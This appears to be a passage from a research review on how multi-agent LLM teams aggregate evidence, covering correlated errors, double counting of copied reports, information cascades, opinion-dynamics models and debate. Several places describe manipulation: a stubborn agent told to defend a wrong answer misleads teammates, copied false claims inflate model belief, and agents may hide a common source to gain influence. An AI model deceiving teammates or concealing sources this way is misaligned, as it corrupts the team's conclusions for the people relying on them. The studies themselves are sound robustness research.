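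Agents built on the same model can share errors even without any documents. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions before the agents had communicated. Across the questions, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.906 if the answers came from the same model and 0.591 if they came from different models. Thirty agents were therefore equivalent to 1.10 independent agents if they used the same model, or 1.65 if they used different ones.

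Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of thirty copies of the same model reduced a single agent's error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers to each question had been unbiased and independent, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Each model tends to be wrong about a given question in the same direction every time, so asking it again produces much the same error. After the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated between teammates, so the agents weren't influencing one another. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, although this pattern explained only about 17% of the shared error.

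Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, quadrupled the spread of answers but changed team error by about 1% at most. This result supports Douven's definition of diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than widely spread estimates. Three rounds of debate cut disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. A team that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average of the five single-model teams. But it wasn't clearly better than a team of the best of the five, and none of 4,928 mixtures significantly beat a team of the most accurate model overall. These models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and didn't use extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models.

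Large commercial models have shown highly correlated errors too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But 0.77 probably overstates how similarly the models reason. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so when an unpredictable event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The models are also several generations old.

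Agents can make the same errors without sharing any observations, so dividing out common evidence doesn't fix those errors. A team has to estimate how correlated the agents' errors are from past cases with known answers, or find an agent that makes different mistakes.

### Telling a model to count each source once

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) found that a simple remedy for shared evidence, telling a model to count each source only once, can make a good model worse.

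They generated 2,976 small problems, called worlds. Each has a hidden yes-or-no fact, with a starting probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each have a version of the fact, which may be wrong, and each source issues three reports, which may misstate its version. Any single report is right 65% of the time, but the worlds differ in dependence, δ, which is the correlation between whether one report from a source is right and whether another from the same source is right. At δ = 0, the sources are always right and the reports make independent errors. At δ = 1, each source is right 65% of the time and its reports repeat its version exactly. They generated 744 worlds at each of four levels of δ.

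The prompt told the models the starting probability, the error rates and which reports shared a source, so they had enough information to calculate the exact answer. Let *a* be the chance that a source is right and *e* the chance that a report garbles it. Three "yes" reports from one source have the likelihood ratio

(*a*(1 − *e*)³ + (1 − *a*)*e*³) / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)³ + *ae*³)

At δ = 0.3, *a* is 74.9% and *e* is 19.9%, so the ratio is 2.87. The ratio is 1.86 for one report and would be 6.40 for three independent reports. On a logarithmic scale, the three reports therefore count as 1.70 independent ones. The effective-number formula, which Shao and colleagues credit to Clemen and Winkler, gives a similar number, 1.88.

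Suppose all six reports say "yes" and the starting probability is 50%. Counting each source once gives the same answer at every level of dependence:

| Dependence (δ) | Worth of three agreeing reports | Correct belief in "yes" | Belief counting each source once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 98% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 83% | 78% |
| 1 | 1 | 78% | 78% |

The instruction is right only when the reports are exact copies. Otherwise, it throws away real evidence.

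Shao and colleagues gave four models each problem with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. They measured the squared distance between each model's answer and the exact one. With independent reports (δ = 0), the averages were:

| Model | Error without the instruction | Error with it | Answers that matched the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 744 of 744 |
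| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.000 | 0.044 | 744 of 744 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 727 of 744 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.079 | 0.065 | 165 of 744 |

The two strongest models were almost always right until they were instructed to ignore evidence. They followed the instruction perfectly and did worse. Luna's answers mostly stayed too close to the starting probability. It rarely followed the instruction, but receiving it still moved Luna's answers in a helpful direction on average.

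Without the instruction, Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of δ, and counted three exact copies as 2.9 independent reports. The instruction increased Haiku's error at δ = 0 and 0.3, but reduced it at 0.6 and 1. With exact copies, the error fell from 0.031 to 0.001.

Some of the harm comes from using each source's earliest report. If a source's three reports split two to one, the earliest disagrees with the other two a third of the time. Taking the majority from each source would have an expected error of 0.019 at δ = 0, compared with 0.045 for the earliest report. It would also do better at δ = 0.3 and 0.6. Shao and colleagues calculated this but didn't test it on the models. They tested a milder note, which warned against both overcounting and undercounting but gave no rule. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less with exact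 copies. Simply grouping the reports by source made little difference.

The strong models were also less accurate without the error rates. In a smaller test, Shao and colleagues replaced the rates and the value of δ with a verbal description of the dependence, and the share of answers that matched the exact answer fell from 100% to 32% for Opus and 44% for Sol. A team considering a count-once instruction should therefore test its own model with and without the instruction on cases with known answers.

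### Recognizing copies

Identical reports can justify different beliefs, as in Satopää and colleagues' coin example, so agents can't always recognize copies by reading them. Bara calculates the minimum resulting error. With even starting odds and two agreeing reports that are each right 70% of the time, an agent should be 70% sure if one is a copy of the other and 84% sure if they are independent. Any rule that uses only the reports must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of these cases.

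Similar wording is an unreliable clue that reports share evidence, since two agents may describe different evidence in the same way, or the same evidence differently. Bara tested a program that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations. Each set had four reports, drawn from either one memo or four. The average number of groups changed by 1.43 when the wording changed, but by only 0.04 when the number of memos changed. The wording came from artificial templates designed to expose this weakness, so ordinary reports may be easier to sort.

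In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) studied the problem in news, where copying is common. In a sample of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019, they linked 18.9% to a near-copy from another outlet. They then showed language models identical reports of a false claim about an invented person, attributed to different invented outlets, and asked whether the claim was true. The table gives the share of 80 such claims that each model accepted. For the last column, the models also saw a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

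| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 3 copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 55% | 44% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 78% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 86% | 85% | 0% |

The two smaller models accepted claims far more often after seeing three copies than after one report, and the note made no significant difference. They accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three, and it is unclear why. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. It should have accepted claims from three reprints as often as claims from one report, which was 64% of the time, but it accepted none. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people that came with the note. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and Shao and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones can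 do better when they have the error rates.

Removing copies before a model sees them worked better than explaining them to the model. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed each model only one report from every detected group of copies. This cut the share of copied lies the models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims by at most 4.2 points on average.

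This method depends on detecting which reports share a source. A program that compared wording found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. Another test checked whether a later report contained new names, numbers or other details. It caught 91% of rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But when people wrote two articles from the same source, the test recognized only 17% of the pairs as sharing a source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

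Counting groups of copies is riskier than showing one report from each group, because an undetected copy looks like a second source. If a detector misses each copy 8% of the time, an attacker who sends ten copies has a 57% chance of getting at least one past it.

### What a message must record

The sender usually knows where its evidence came from, so it is better for the sender to record this than for the receiver to guess. A useful record would include:

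| Information | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| An identifier for each original observation | Counting an observation again when it returns by another route |
| Whether the sender made the observation, copied it or summarized it, and from which message | Treating a summary as new evidence |
| The odds before and after each observation | Dividing out the wrong amount |
| The model and instructions that interpreted the evidence | Overlooking shared misreadings |
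| When the event happened, and which earlier report this one replaces | Counting a correction as a second observation |

In the outage, an agent could send "alert 17, 3 to 1 for network; log 2, 2 to 1 for database". Each receiver keeps one entry per identifier and multiplies the ratios. Once all four agents have every entry, they all reach 3 to 16, no matter what order the messages came in or how often they went round a loop. This method doesn't need a central planner, but the list grows with the number of observations. An ordinary program should do the multiplication, because models don't reliably use information about sources. When Metales and colleagues gave phi4 a table showing that three reports came from the same wire story, it still accepted 88% of the false claims.

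*A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (Bezerra and Yamazaki, 2026) gives an example of such records for teams of robots and sensors. Each report has a source, a claimed value, a confidence level, the times the event happened and the report arrived, a label for the state of the machine it describes, and a link to any report it replaces. The records also show which sensor measures which machine. Without that information, one model's accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points on problems that depended on it.

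A record can show that two reports have a common origin, but it can't prove that they don't. Bara notes that separate datasets may sample the same population, and that agents may hide a common source if independent evidence gets them more influence. Honest agents can also overlook a common source. If all four outage logs copied their warnings from the same monitoring program, the team has only one warning. The correct odds for "network" are 3 × ½, which is a probability of 60%. Unless the records mention that program, the team will count the warning four times and be 84% sure of "database".

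## Exchanging opinions in sequence or between neighbours

In many teams, agents share opinions instead of records of evidence. They either answer in turn, each after hearing the earlier answers, or revise their opinions over several rounds after hearing from a few neighbours. An agent's influence then depends on when it speaks and whom it can reach, which may be unrelated to what it knows.

### Speaking in turn

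*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks A is slightly more likely to be better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. One tip favours A and 99 favour B, but the person with the tip for A chooses first and picks A. The second person can infer that tip, which cancels out their own, so they fall back on the shared starting belief and also pick A. They would have picked A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice and is in the same position as the second. The same is true of everyone after them, so all 100 people choose A.

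In a paper published the same year, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called this an informational cascade. In a cascade, each agent reasonably ignores its own evidence and copies the agents before it, so later agents learn nothing from its choice.

Suppose a network fault and a database fault are equally likely, and each agent has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. The agents give their answers in turn. If the evidence supports both faults equally, an agent goes with its own signal.

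1. The first agent names the fault its signal points to.
2. The second agent also names the fault its own signal points to, since a conflicting signal would leave the evidence tied. Everyone can therefore infer the first two signals.
3. If those two signals agree, they outweigh the third agent's signal, so it copies them whatever it has seen. The fourth agent learns nothing from this and does the same, as does every agent after it.
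4. If the first two signals disagree, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

Two successive signals are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. A cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 15.5%, however many agents follow. A cascade forms within the first ten agents 98.7% of the time. If 25 agents voted on their own signals instead, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

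An observer who sees a hundred agents agree in such a cascade has only two signals' worth of evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues stressed that this also makes a cascade fragile. An agent with a contrary signal that was right 90% of the time would have good reason to break the cascade.

The cascade depends on agents sending only their conclusions. If they sent probabilities instead, the third agent would report 93% if its signal agreed with the first two and 70% if it didn't, so the fourth could work out the third agent's signal.

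The four outage agents would be in a cascade from the first answer, since each of them says "network" whatever its log contains.

### Herding among language models

Language models also follow early choices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Each LLM agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of them to recommend. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents saw no one else's recommendations. Eight groups of 720 saw a running count of each song's recommendations, and eight more saw the counts with the songs listed in order of popularity.

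For all 13 models, when the lists were ranked, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to the independent agents did. Hashemi and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure how far each group's recommendations were from those of the independent agents. On average, the LLM groups diverged about four times as far as the human groups when the lists were ranked, and about nine times as far when they weren't.

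The human groups tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 groups, the songs' popularity matched their independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. The LLM groups showed no consistent correction, and with ranked lists the average change was close to zero. More capable models herded less, but this didn't guarantee correction. With ranked lists, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did.

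The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics. Songs have no right answer, so the experiment shows that agents follow one another but not that this makes them less accurate. The agents herded partly because a song that nobody picked couldn't get a recommendation, however good its lyrics were, and not only because they discounted their own judgment. When agents could pick 12 songs instead of four, the herding weakened but did not disappear. A team investigating an outage could have the same problem if its agents read only the logs that other agents had already flagged.

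### Repeated averaging

Agents that revise their views over several rounds need a different model. The simplest comes from DeGroot's *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), in which each agent repeatedly replaces its belief with a weighted average of the beliefs it hears, usually including its own:

*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *b*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *b*ⱼ(*t*) is agent *j*'s belief in round *t*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives it. Each agent's weights add up to 1. If information can travel from every agent to every other, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own belief, they all converge on the same number:

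final belief = Σⱼ πⱼ *b*ⱼ(0), where πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ

The influence πⱼ is agent *j*'s weight in the final answer. An agent has a lot of influence if influential agents give its opinion a lot of weight.

In a star network of ten agents, the centre hears all ten beliefs, including its own, and each outer agent hears only its own and the centre's. If each agent weights everything it hears equally, the centre gives each belief a weight of 1/10, and each outer agent gives its two beliefs a weight of 1/2 each. An agent's influence is then proportional to the number of beliefs it hears, which is ten for the centre and two for each outer agent. The centre therefore has 10/28 of the influence, or 36%, and each outer agent has 7%.

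If the ten initial beliefs have independent errors of the same typical size, the effective number of reports is 1/Σπⱼ² = 784/136 ≈ 5.8. The reduction from ten comes entirely from unequal influence, whereas the earlier formula measured the loss from correlated errors.

| Ten agents, equal weights | Largest influence | Effective number of reports | Time to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | 10% | 10 | One round |
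| Star | 36% | 5.8 | Disagreement halves every round |
| Ring, each hearing two neighbours | 10% | 10 | Disagreement halves about every five rounds |

A ring is slow but uses every agent's belief equally, while a star is fast but relies heavily on one agent.

Adding agents to the star barely helps, because the centre always keeps more than a third of the influence. The effective number of reports therefore stays below 9, even with a million agents. Golub and Jackson (2010) show more generally in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that when initial beliefs are right on average and have independent errors, a growing crowd converges on the truth if and only if the largest individual influence shrinks to zero.

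That condition doesn't help with a hidden profile, where the initial beliefs are wrong in the same direction. An average can't fall outside the range of its inputs, so the outage agents would stay at 60% however long they talked.

### Agents that hold on to their first opinion

Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social Influence and Opinions*, added an attachment to each agent's first opinion:

*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − λᵢ) *b*ᵢ(0) + λᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *b*ⱼ(*t*)

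At λᵢ = 1, this is DeGroot's model, and at λᵢ = 0, the agent never changes its opinion. In between, agents can disagree forever. For example, if two agents start at 20% and 80%, and each repeatedly averages its own first opinion with the other's current one, they settle at 40% and 60%.

If one agent never updates and the others have no attachment to their first opinions, it eventually draws all of them to its view. For example, suppose ten agents all hear one another, and nine start at 80% while one stays at 20%. The nine give each of the ten beliefs equal weight, so their distance from 20% shrinks by a tenth every round. They reach 41% after ten rounds and 27% after twenty.

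Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) show in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* that in any connected network, the other agents' beliefs end up matching the stubborn agent's. Suppose the beliefs have stopped changing and some still differ from the stubborn agent's. The belief furthest from it is an average of beliefs that are no further away, so those must all be equally far away. The same is true of the beliefs averaged to produce those, and so on along the network until the chain reaches the stubborn agent, whose distance is zero. This is a contradiction, so no difference can remain.

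If the nine agents gave just 10% of their weight to their first opinions, they would settle at 52% instead of 20%. The mathematics is the same whether the stubborn agent is wrong or is the only one that has read the decisive log.

Abedini and colleagues also tested stubbornness by instructing one agent in each team of six LLM agents to defend a wrong answer. On average, that agent led 65% of the others from a right answer to a wrong one when it was at the centre of a star network, 33% when all the agents were connected to each other, and 24% when it was at the edge of a star.

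Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found a much smaller effect. He measured how eight small open-weight models changed a stated probability after hearing one from a peer, then simulated 10,000 agents that responded in the same way. Even when 10% of the agents never changed their view, the average belief moved by at most 15 percentage points. Under DeGroot's model, with each agent moving halfway to a random neighbour's view, the average belief of the other agents would have risen from 50% to about 85% in the same 30 rounds. The stubborn agents usually kept the population from agreeing rather than winning the others over. In the simulation based on Qwen2.5-3B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%.

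The difference may be partly because Abedini and colleagues' stubborn agent could argue its case to the same few agents for ten rounds, whereas Dhayalkar's simulated agents responded to short messages stating a probability, each from a randomly chosen neighbour.

### What happens in human groups

When people average one another's estimates, their estimates become more alike, but experiments differ on whether they also become less accurate. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students factual questions, such as the length of a border, and let them revise their estimates four times. Some saw the other students' estimates or the average, and the rest saw neither. Seeing other estimates made the group less diverse and the students more confident, without making the group substantially more accurate.

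Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence could make a group's average estimate more accurate. They put people in online groups of 40 and had them estimate each quantity three times. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, the average became more accurate even though the estimates became more alike. When one person was at the centre of the network, accuracy depended on whether that person's estimate pulled the group toward the truth.

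The groups with equal connections improved because people who were more accurate at first also revised less. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people say 90 and 150, for an average of 120. If the first moves a tenth of the way toward the second, and the second moves halfway toward the first, they end at 96 and 120, for an average of 108. If both had moved by the same fraction, the average would have stayed at 120.

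Social influence reduced diversity in all of these experiments. Lorenz and colleagues tested only twelve groups of twelve, so they may have missed a modest gain in accuracy. The mechanism that Becker and colleagues found would help a team of AI agents only if the better-informed agents were also less influenced by the others.

### Do language models follow these formulas?

Abedini and colleagues found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model described LLM agents well. They tested six models in teams of four to eight agents, which answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and the choice of software tools and reported probabilities in each round. The fitted formula accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in beliefs over ten rounds. When they fitted it only to the earlier rounds, it still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

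*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) reports that LLM agents' beliefs can leave the range of their initial beliefs, which neither classical model allows. Three agents diagnosed a disease from the same list of symptoms, then revised their answers for five rounds, each reading one neighbour's answer. With Llama-3.1-70B, an agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the initial range in 77% of runs. In one run, it rose from 60% to 93%, higher than any agent's initial probability.

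Pokharel and Dantu attribute this to a hidden anchor, a belief of the model's own that keeps pulling the agent toward it and may lie outside the initial range. Adding such an anchor greatly improved predictions of new runs for Llama but not for the other two models, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, which went more than 10 points above the range in only 23% and 27% of runs. The anchor is inferred from the agents' answers, and nobody has found it inside the model.

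The two papers also measure fit differently. Abedini and colleagues measured how well the formula predicted beliefs, while Pokharel and Dantu measured how well it predicted changes in belief. If beliefs change slowly, a formula can score well on the first measure by predicting little change. On the second measure, the Friedkin–Johnsen model accounted for only 30% to 37% of the variation, even in the runs used to fit it. The high scores in Abedini and colleagues' experiments are therefore weaker evidence than they look.

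Agents with separate evidence often should move outside the range of their initial opinions. But Pokharel and Dantu's agents were all given the same symptoms, so their rising confidence didn't come from new observations. Llama moved the most and was the least accurate, settling on the right disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the others.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz et al., 2026) also supports the idea that models drift toward views of their own. The researchers assigned opinions on climate change, vaccines and gun control to groups of 30 agents. Including a pull toward one opinion for each language model and topic reduced the error in their predictions of a group's average opinion by up to 88%. The predictions gave an agent's first opinion at most 4% of the weight, although the prompts kept reminding agents of it. The researchers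 caution that the pull may partly reflect their prompts or the way they scored opinions.

This seems to conflict with the good Friedkin–Johnsen fit, which relies on attachment to first opinions. One possible explanation is that most of Abedini and colleagues' agents chose their own first answers, so a pull toward the model's own view would look the same as attachment to a first opinion. Probine and colleagues assigned the opinions, which separates the two effects.

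In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) also assigned the agents' first opinions, using groups of 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The groups usually reached agreement, but DeGroot's formula correctly predicted their final position (for, neutral or against) only 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups tended to end up against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

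DeGroot's model did predict how quickly the agents would agree. Disagreement should halve every ln 2/(−ln|λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the table of weights with the second-largest absolute value. That is about three rounds if |λ₂| is 0.8 and nearly seven if it is 0.9. The measured times closely matched this prediction. An engineer could therefore use the formula to estimate how many rounds a team needs to agree, but not to tell whether the agreement will reflect the agents' evidence.

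### Does the shape of the network matter?

Dhayalkar found that connectivity explained almost none of the variation in his simulated populations' final beliefs. In smaller groups of 12 real LLM agents, changing the network moved the final belief in a false claim by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) found that exchanging opinions had a modest effect on groups of 25 agents, compared with the same agents repeatedly revising their views alone. The groups ended with less varied opinions in 98 of 108 runs, but the variance of the solo agents' opinions also fell by 44% on average. The network's shape affected how often groups ended in agreement or divided, but didn't determine which outcome a group reached.

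Network shape mattered much more when agents decided whether to share a social media post. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents how many of their contacts had shared it. When 20% of an agent's contacts had shared a post, an agent with 10 contacts shared it at most 1% of the time, while an agent with 100 contacts shared it 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Agents with more contacts can therefore spread a post that others would ignore, so for most of the posts tested, sharing became widespread more easily in networks with highly connected hubs. The experiment used a single small model, Mistral 7B.

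| Study | What the agents did | What shape affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yazici and colleagues | Debated topics from assigned positions | Speed of agreement, but apparently not the final view |
| Dhayalkar | Updated their belief in a claim | Almost nothing about the final belief |
| Fadel and colleagues | Debated topics from assigned positions | How often each outcome occurred |
| Baumann and Starnini | Decided whether to share a post | How far the post spread |
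| Abedini and colleagues | Answered questions with one stubborn colleague | How many agents the stubborn one misled |

These results are less contradictory than they look. Yazici and colleagues and Dhayalkar scattered the starting opinions at random, so no position in the network had better information than any other. DeGroot's model would also predict that shape has little effect on the final belief in a large network without dominant hubs, because a weighted average of randomly placed opinions is close to the plain average. In that model, connectivity affects how quickly opinions converge. Dhayalkar's null result on connectivity is therefore not strong evidence against the classical theory. His finding that, for some models, the final belief hardly depended on the starting beliefs is stronger evidence against it.

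The network's shape matters more when one agent differs from the rest, as in Abedini and colleagues' experiment. The same is true of a team whose members hold local knowledge, because an agent's position determines which teammates can receive the information that only it has.

### Attention width

An agent may also ignore much of what its network lets it hear. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, model this with a number β, the attention width. Agent *i* gives each source *j* a score *s*ᵢⱼ, which is higher if *i* hears from *j* often and if *j* is central to the network. The weight it gives *j* is

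*C*ᵢⱼ = *s*ᵢⱼ^(1/β) / Σₖ *s*ᵢₖ^(1/β)

Suppose an agent hears from two colleagues with scores of 2 and 1. A lower β narrows the agent's attention to the higher-scoring colleague, who gets 52% of the weight at β = 10, two-thirds at β = 1, and 99.9% at β = 0.1.

If attention is narrow enough and the same agent is everyone else's top source, the effective number of reports is at most 8, however large the team is. It approaches 2 as attention narrows further, because everyone listens to the central agent, which listens mainly to one other agent. With wide attention, agents give roughly equal weight to everything they hear, so the effective number for the ten-agent star returns to 5.8. When listening is mutual, wide attention uses all the reports equally only if every agent hears the same number of others.

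Liu and colleagues tested this on hidden-profile tasks from HiddenBench, with 24 copies of Qwen2.5-7B that each held a different clue. They put a confident agent with a wrong answer at the centre. Widening the agents' attention from narrow to wide raised accuracy by 64 percentage points. Without the wrong agent, narrow attention no longer caused a collapse, so the main problem seems to have been which agent the others attended to, not just how few messages each agent read.

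Liu and colleagues implemented the width by showing each agent only the messages from the smallest set of other agents that covered 90% of its calculated weights. They didn't measure attention inside the language model, so the experiment shows the effect of filtering messages in favour of central agents, but not whether models given every message would ignore most of them.

Their proposed correction gives each source a divisor, which starts at 1. Each agent divides the weight it gives a source by that source's divisor, then rescales its weights to add up to 1. After each round, each source multiplies its divisor by the total weight it received from all agents. A total of 3 therefore triples the divisor, and a total of 0.5 halves it. If the divisors stop changing, every source receives a total of exactly 1, so all the agents have equal influence. This needs no central planner, since each source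 can broadcast its own divisor.

With narrow attention, updating the prices once per round raised accuracy on the hidden-profile tasks from 10% to 61% over the discussion. In Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden adversary, accuracy rose only from 5% to 18%. Even with fully adjusted prices, it would have reached 24%, so unequal attention was not the team's only problem.

Equal influence can also slow agreement. In the ten-agent star, each outer agent would, under the final prices, give the centre 11% of its weight and keep 89% for its own belief. The effective number of reports would rise from 5.8 to 10, but disagreement would take about six rounds to halve, up from one.

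The correction works best when the agents' opinions are equally reliable. If one of the ten has read the decisive log and the others haven't, that agent's opinion still gets only a tenth of the influence.

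## Keeping a correct minority from giving way in discussion

An agent that has read the decisive log can still win over a team that gives it only a tenth of the influence, if its arguments convince the others. The purpose of multi-agent debate is to give it that chance. Du and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe it as follows:

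1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its reasoning.
2. Each agent reads the others' responses and its own previous one, then gives an updated answer, using the others' reasoning "as additional advice".
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, often two or three.
4. The most common final answer becomes the team's answer.

In most debate studies, every agent sees the same question and none has private evidence, though the agents may reason differently.

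These studies still show how readily agents abandon an answer when others disagree. A tendency to follow the majority could make an agent with a private log give way as easily as one with a better argument. But the studies are a poor guide to how often agents *should* change their minds. An agent may lose little by ignoring another attempt at the same question, but if the other agent has a different log, ignoring it means ignoring evidence. The good results for voting in many of these studies also don't carry over to hidden profiles.

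### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In its model, an agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball, so an agent with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. (The full model first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, but each answer's overall chance is the same.) After each round, the agent adds one matching ball for each answer it heard and one for its own.

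Suppose five such agents all hear one another:

1. Each is right with probability 60%, so on average three of the five answers are right.
2. Each agent therefore adds, on average, three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one.
3. Its urn now has an average of six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%.

More generally, suppose an agent has *S* balls, of which a share *p* are for the right answer. It hears *n* answers, each right with average probability *q*. Its expected share after the round is

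(*Sp* + *nq*)/(*S* + *n*)

This equals *p* when *q* = *p*, meaning that the answers an agent hears are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. The model assumes this symmetry, which holds if all the agents start with the same belief and all hear one another. The belief is then a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

A particular debate can still raise or lower the agents' accuracy. If four of the five first answers are right, each agent's chance of being right moves to 70%, and if only one is right, it moves to 40%. These changes cancel out on average because the agents count answers without judging them. In this example, one round of debate slightly lowers the accuracy of the final vote, from 68.3% to 66.7%, because the agents have all moved in the same direction and their errors cancel less well.

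The assumption fails when one agent knows more than the rest. Suppose one agent is 80% sure of the right answer and the other four are 40% sure, and each has five balls. After one round, the first agent's expected belief is 64% and the others' is 44%. The group's average is still 48%, but the gap between the better-informed agent and the others has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 20.

Choi and colleagues then compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, using teams of five copies of a small model:

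| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| The same form, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |

Voting's advantage for Qwen comes entirely from an arithmetic test, on which voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the two methods scored about the same. For Llama, voting still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded. The average accuracy of individual agents barely changed from round to round, as the model predicts.

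### When agents can recognize a better argument

An agent in the urn model never checks whether an argument is sound. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add that step. After reading the debate, each agent also adds *m* balls according to its own judgment of the arguments. Let δ be the average number of these that go to the right answer, minus the number that would go there if the agent simply repeated its current belief. If the symmetry assumption holds, the agent's expected belief in the right answer changes by

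δ/(*S* + *m* + *n*)

Suppose each of the five agents at 60% adds two balls of its own. An agent that just repeated its current belief would put 1.2 of them on the right answer, on average. If good judgment leads it to put 1.6 there instead, δ is 0.4, and the expected belief rises to 63.3%. If bad arguments persuade the agent, δ is negative and debate makes it less accurate. The gain shrinks in later rounds because the urn already holds more balls. The agents have also read the same messages by then, so their errors become more alike and voting helps less.

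Liu and colleagues trained models to judge arguments better. They took maths problems that a model had answered in conflicting ways, showed it two of its own answers, and rewarded it for reaching the right one. After ordinary training on solving problems alone, one round of debate between five copies of Qwen3-8B changed the team's average accuracy from 54.2% to 53.6%. After the new training, debate raised it from 56.7% to 61.6%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the new training increased the gain from debate less, from 0.8 to 1.7 points. These findings are consistent with the martingale result because the training changes the part of debate that the martingale model of debate leaves out. Giving more weight to agents with good reason to be confident would be another way to break the symmetry.

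Logic puzzles also let agents check a claim, by testing whether it contradicts other statements in the puzzle. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Teams usually had three agents, which discussed one character at a time and then revised their answers. Individual agents solved 35.3% of four-character puzzles before debate and 77.1% after it. With eight characters, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 44.9%. But these figures compare the same agents before and after debate, so some of the gain may come from working through the puzzle again one character at a time.

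### What happens to agents that start out right

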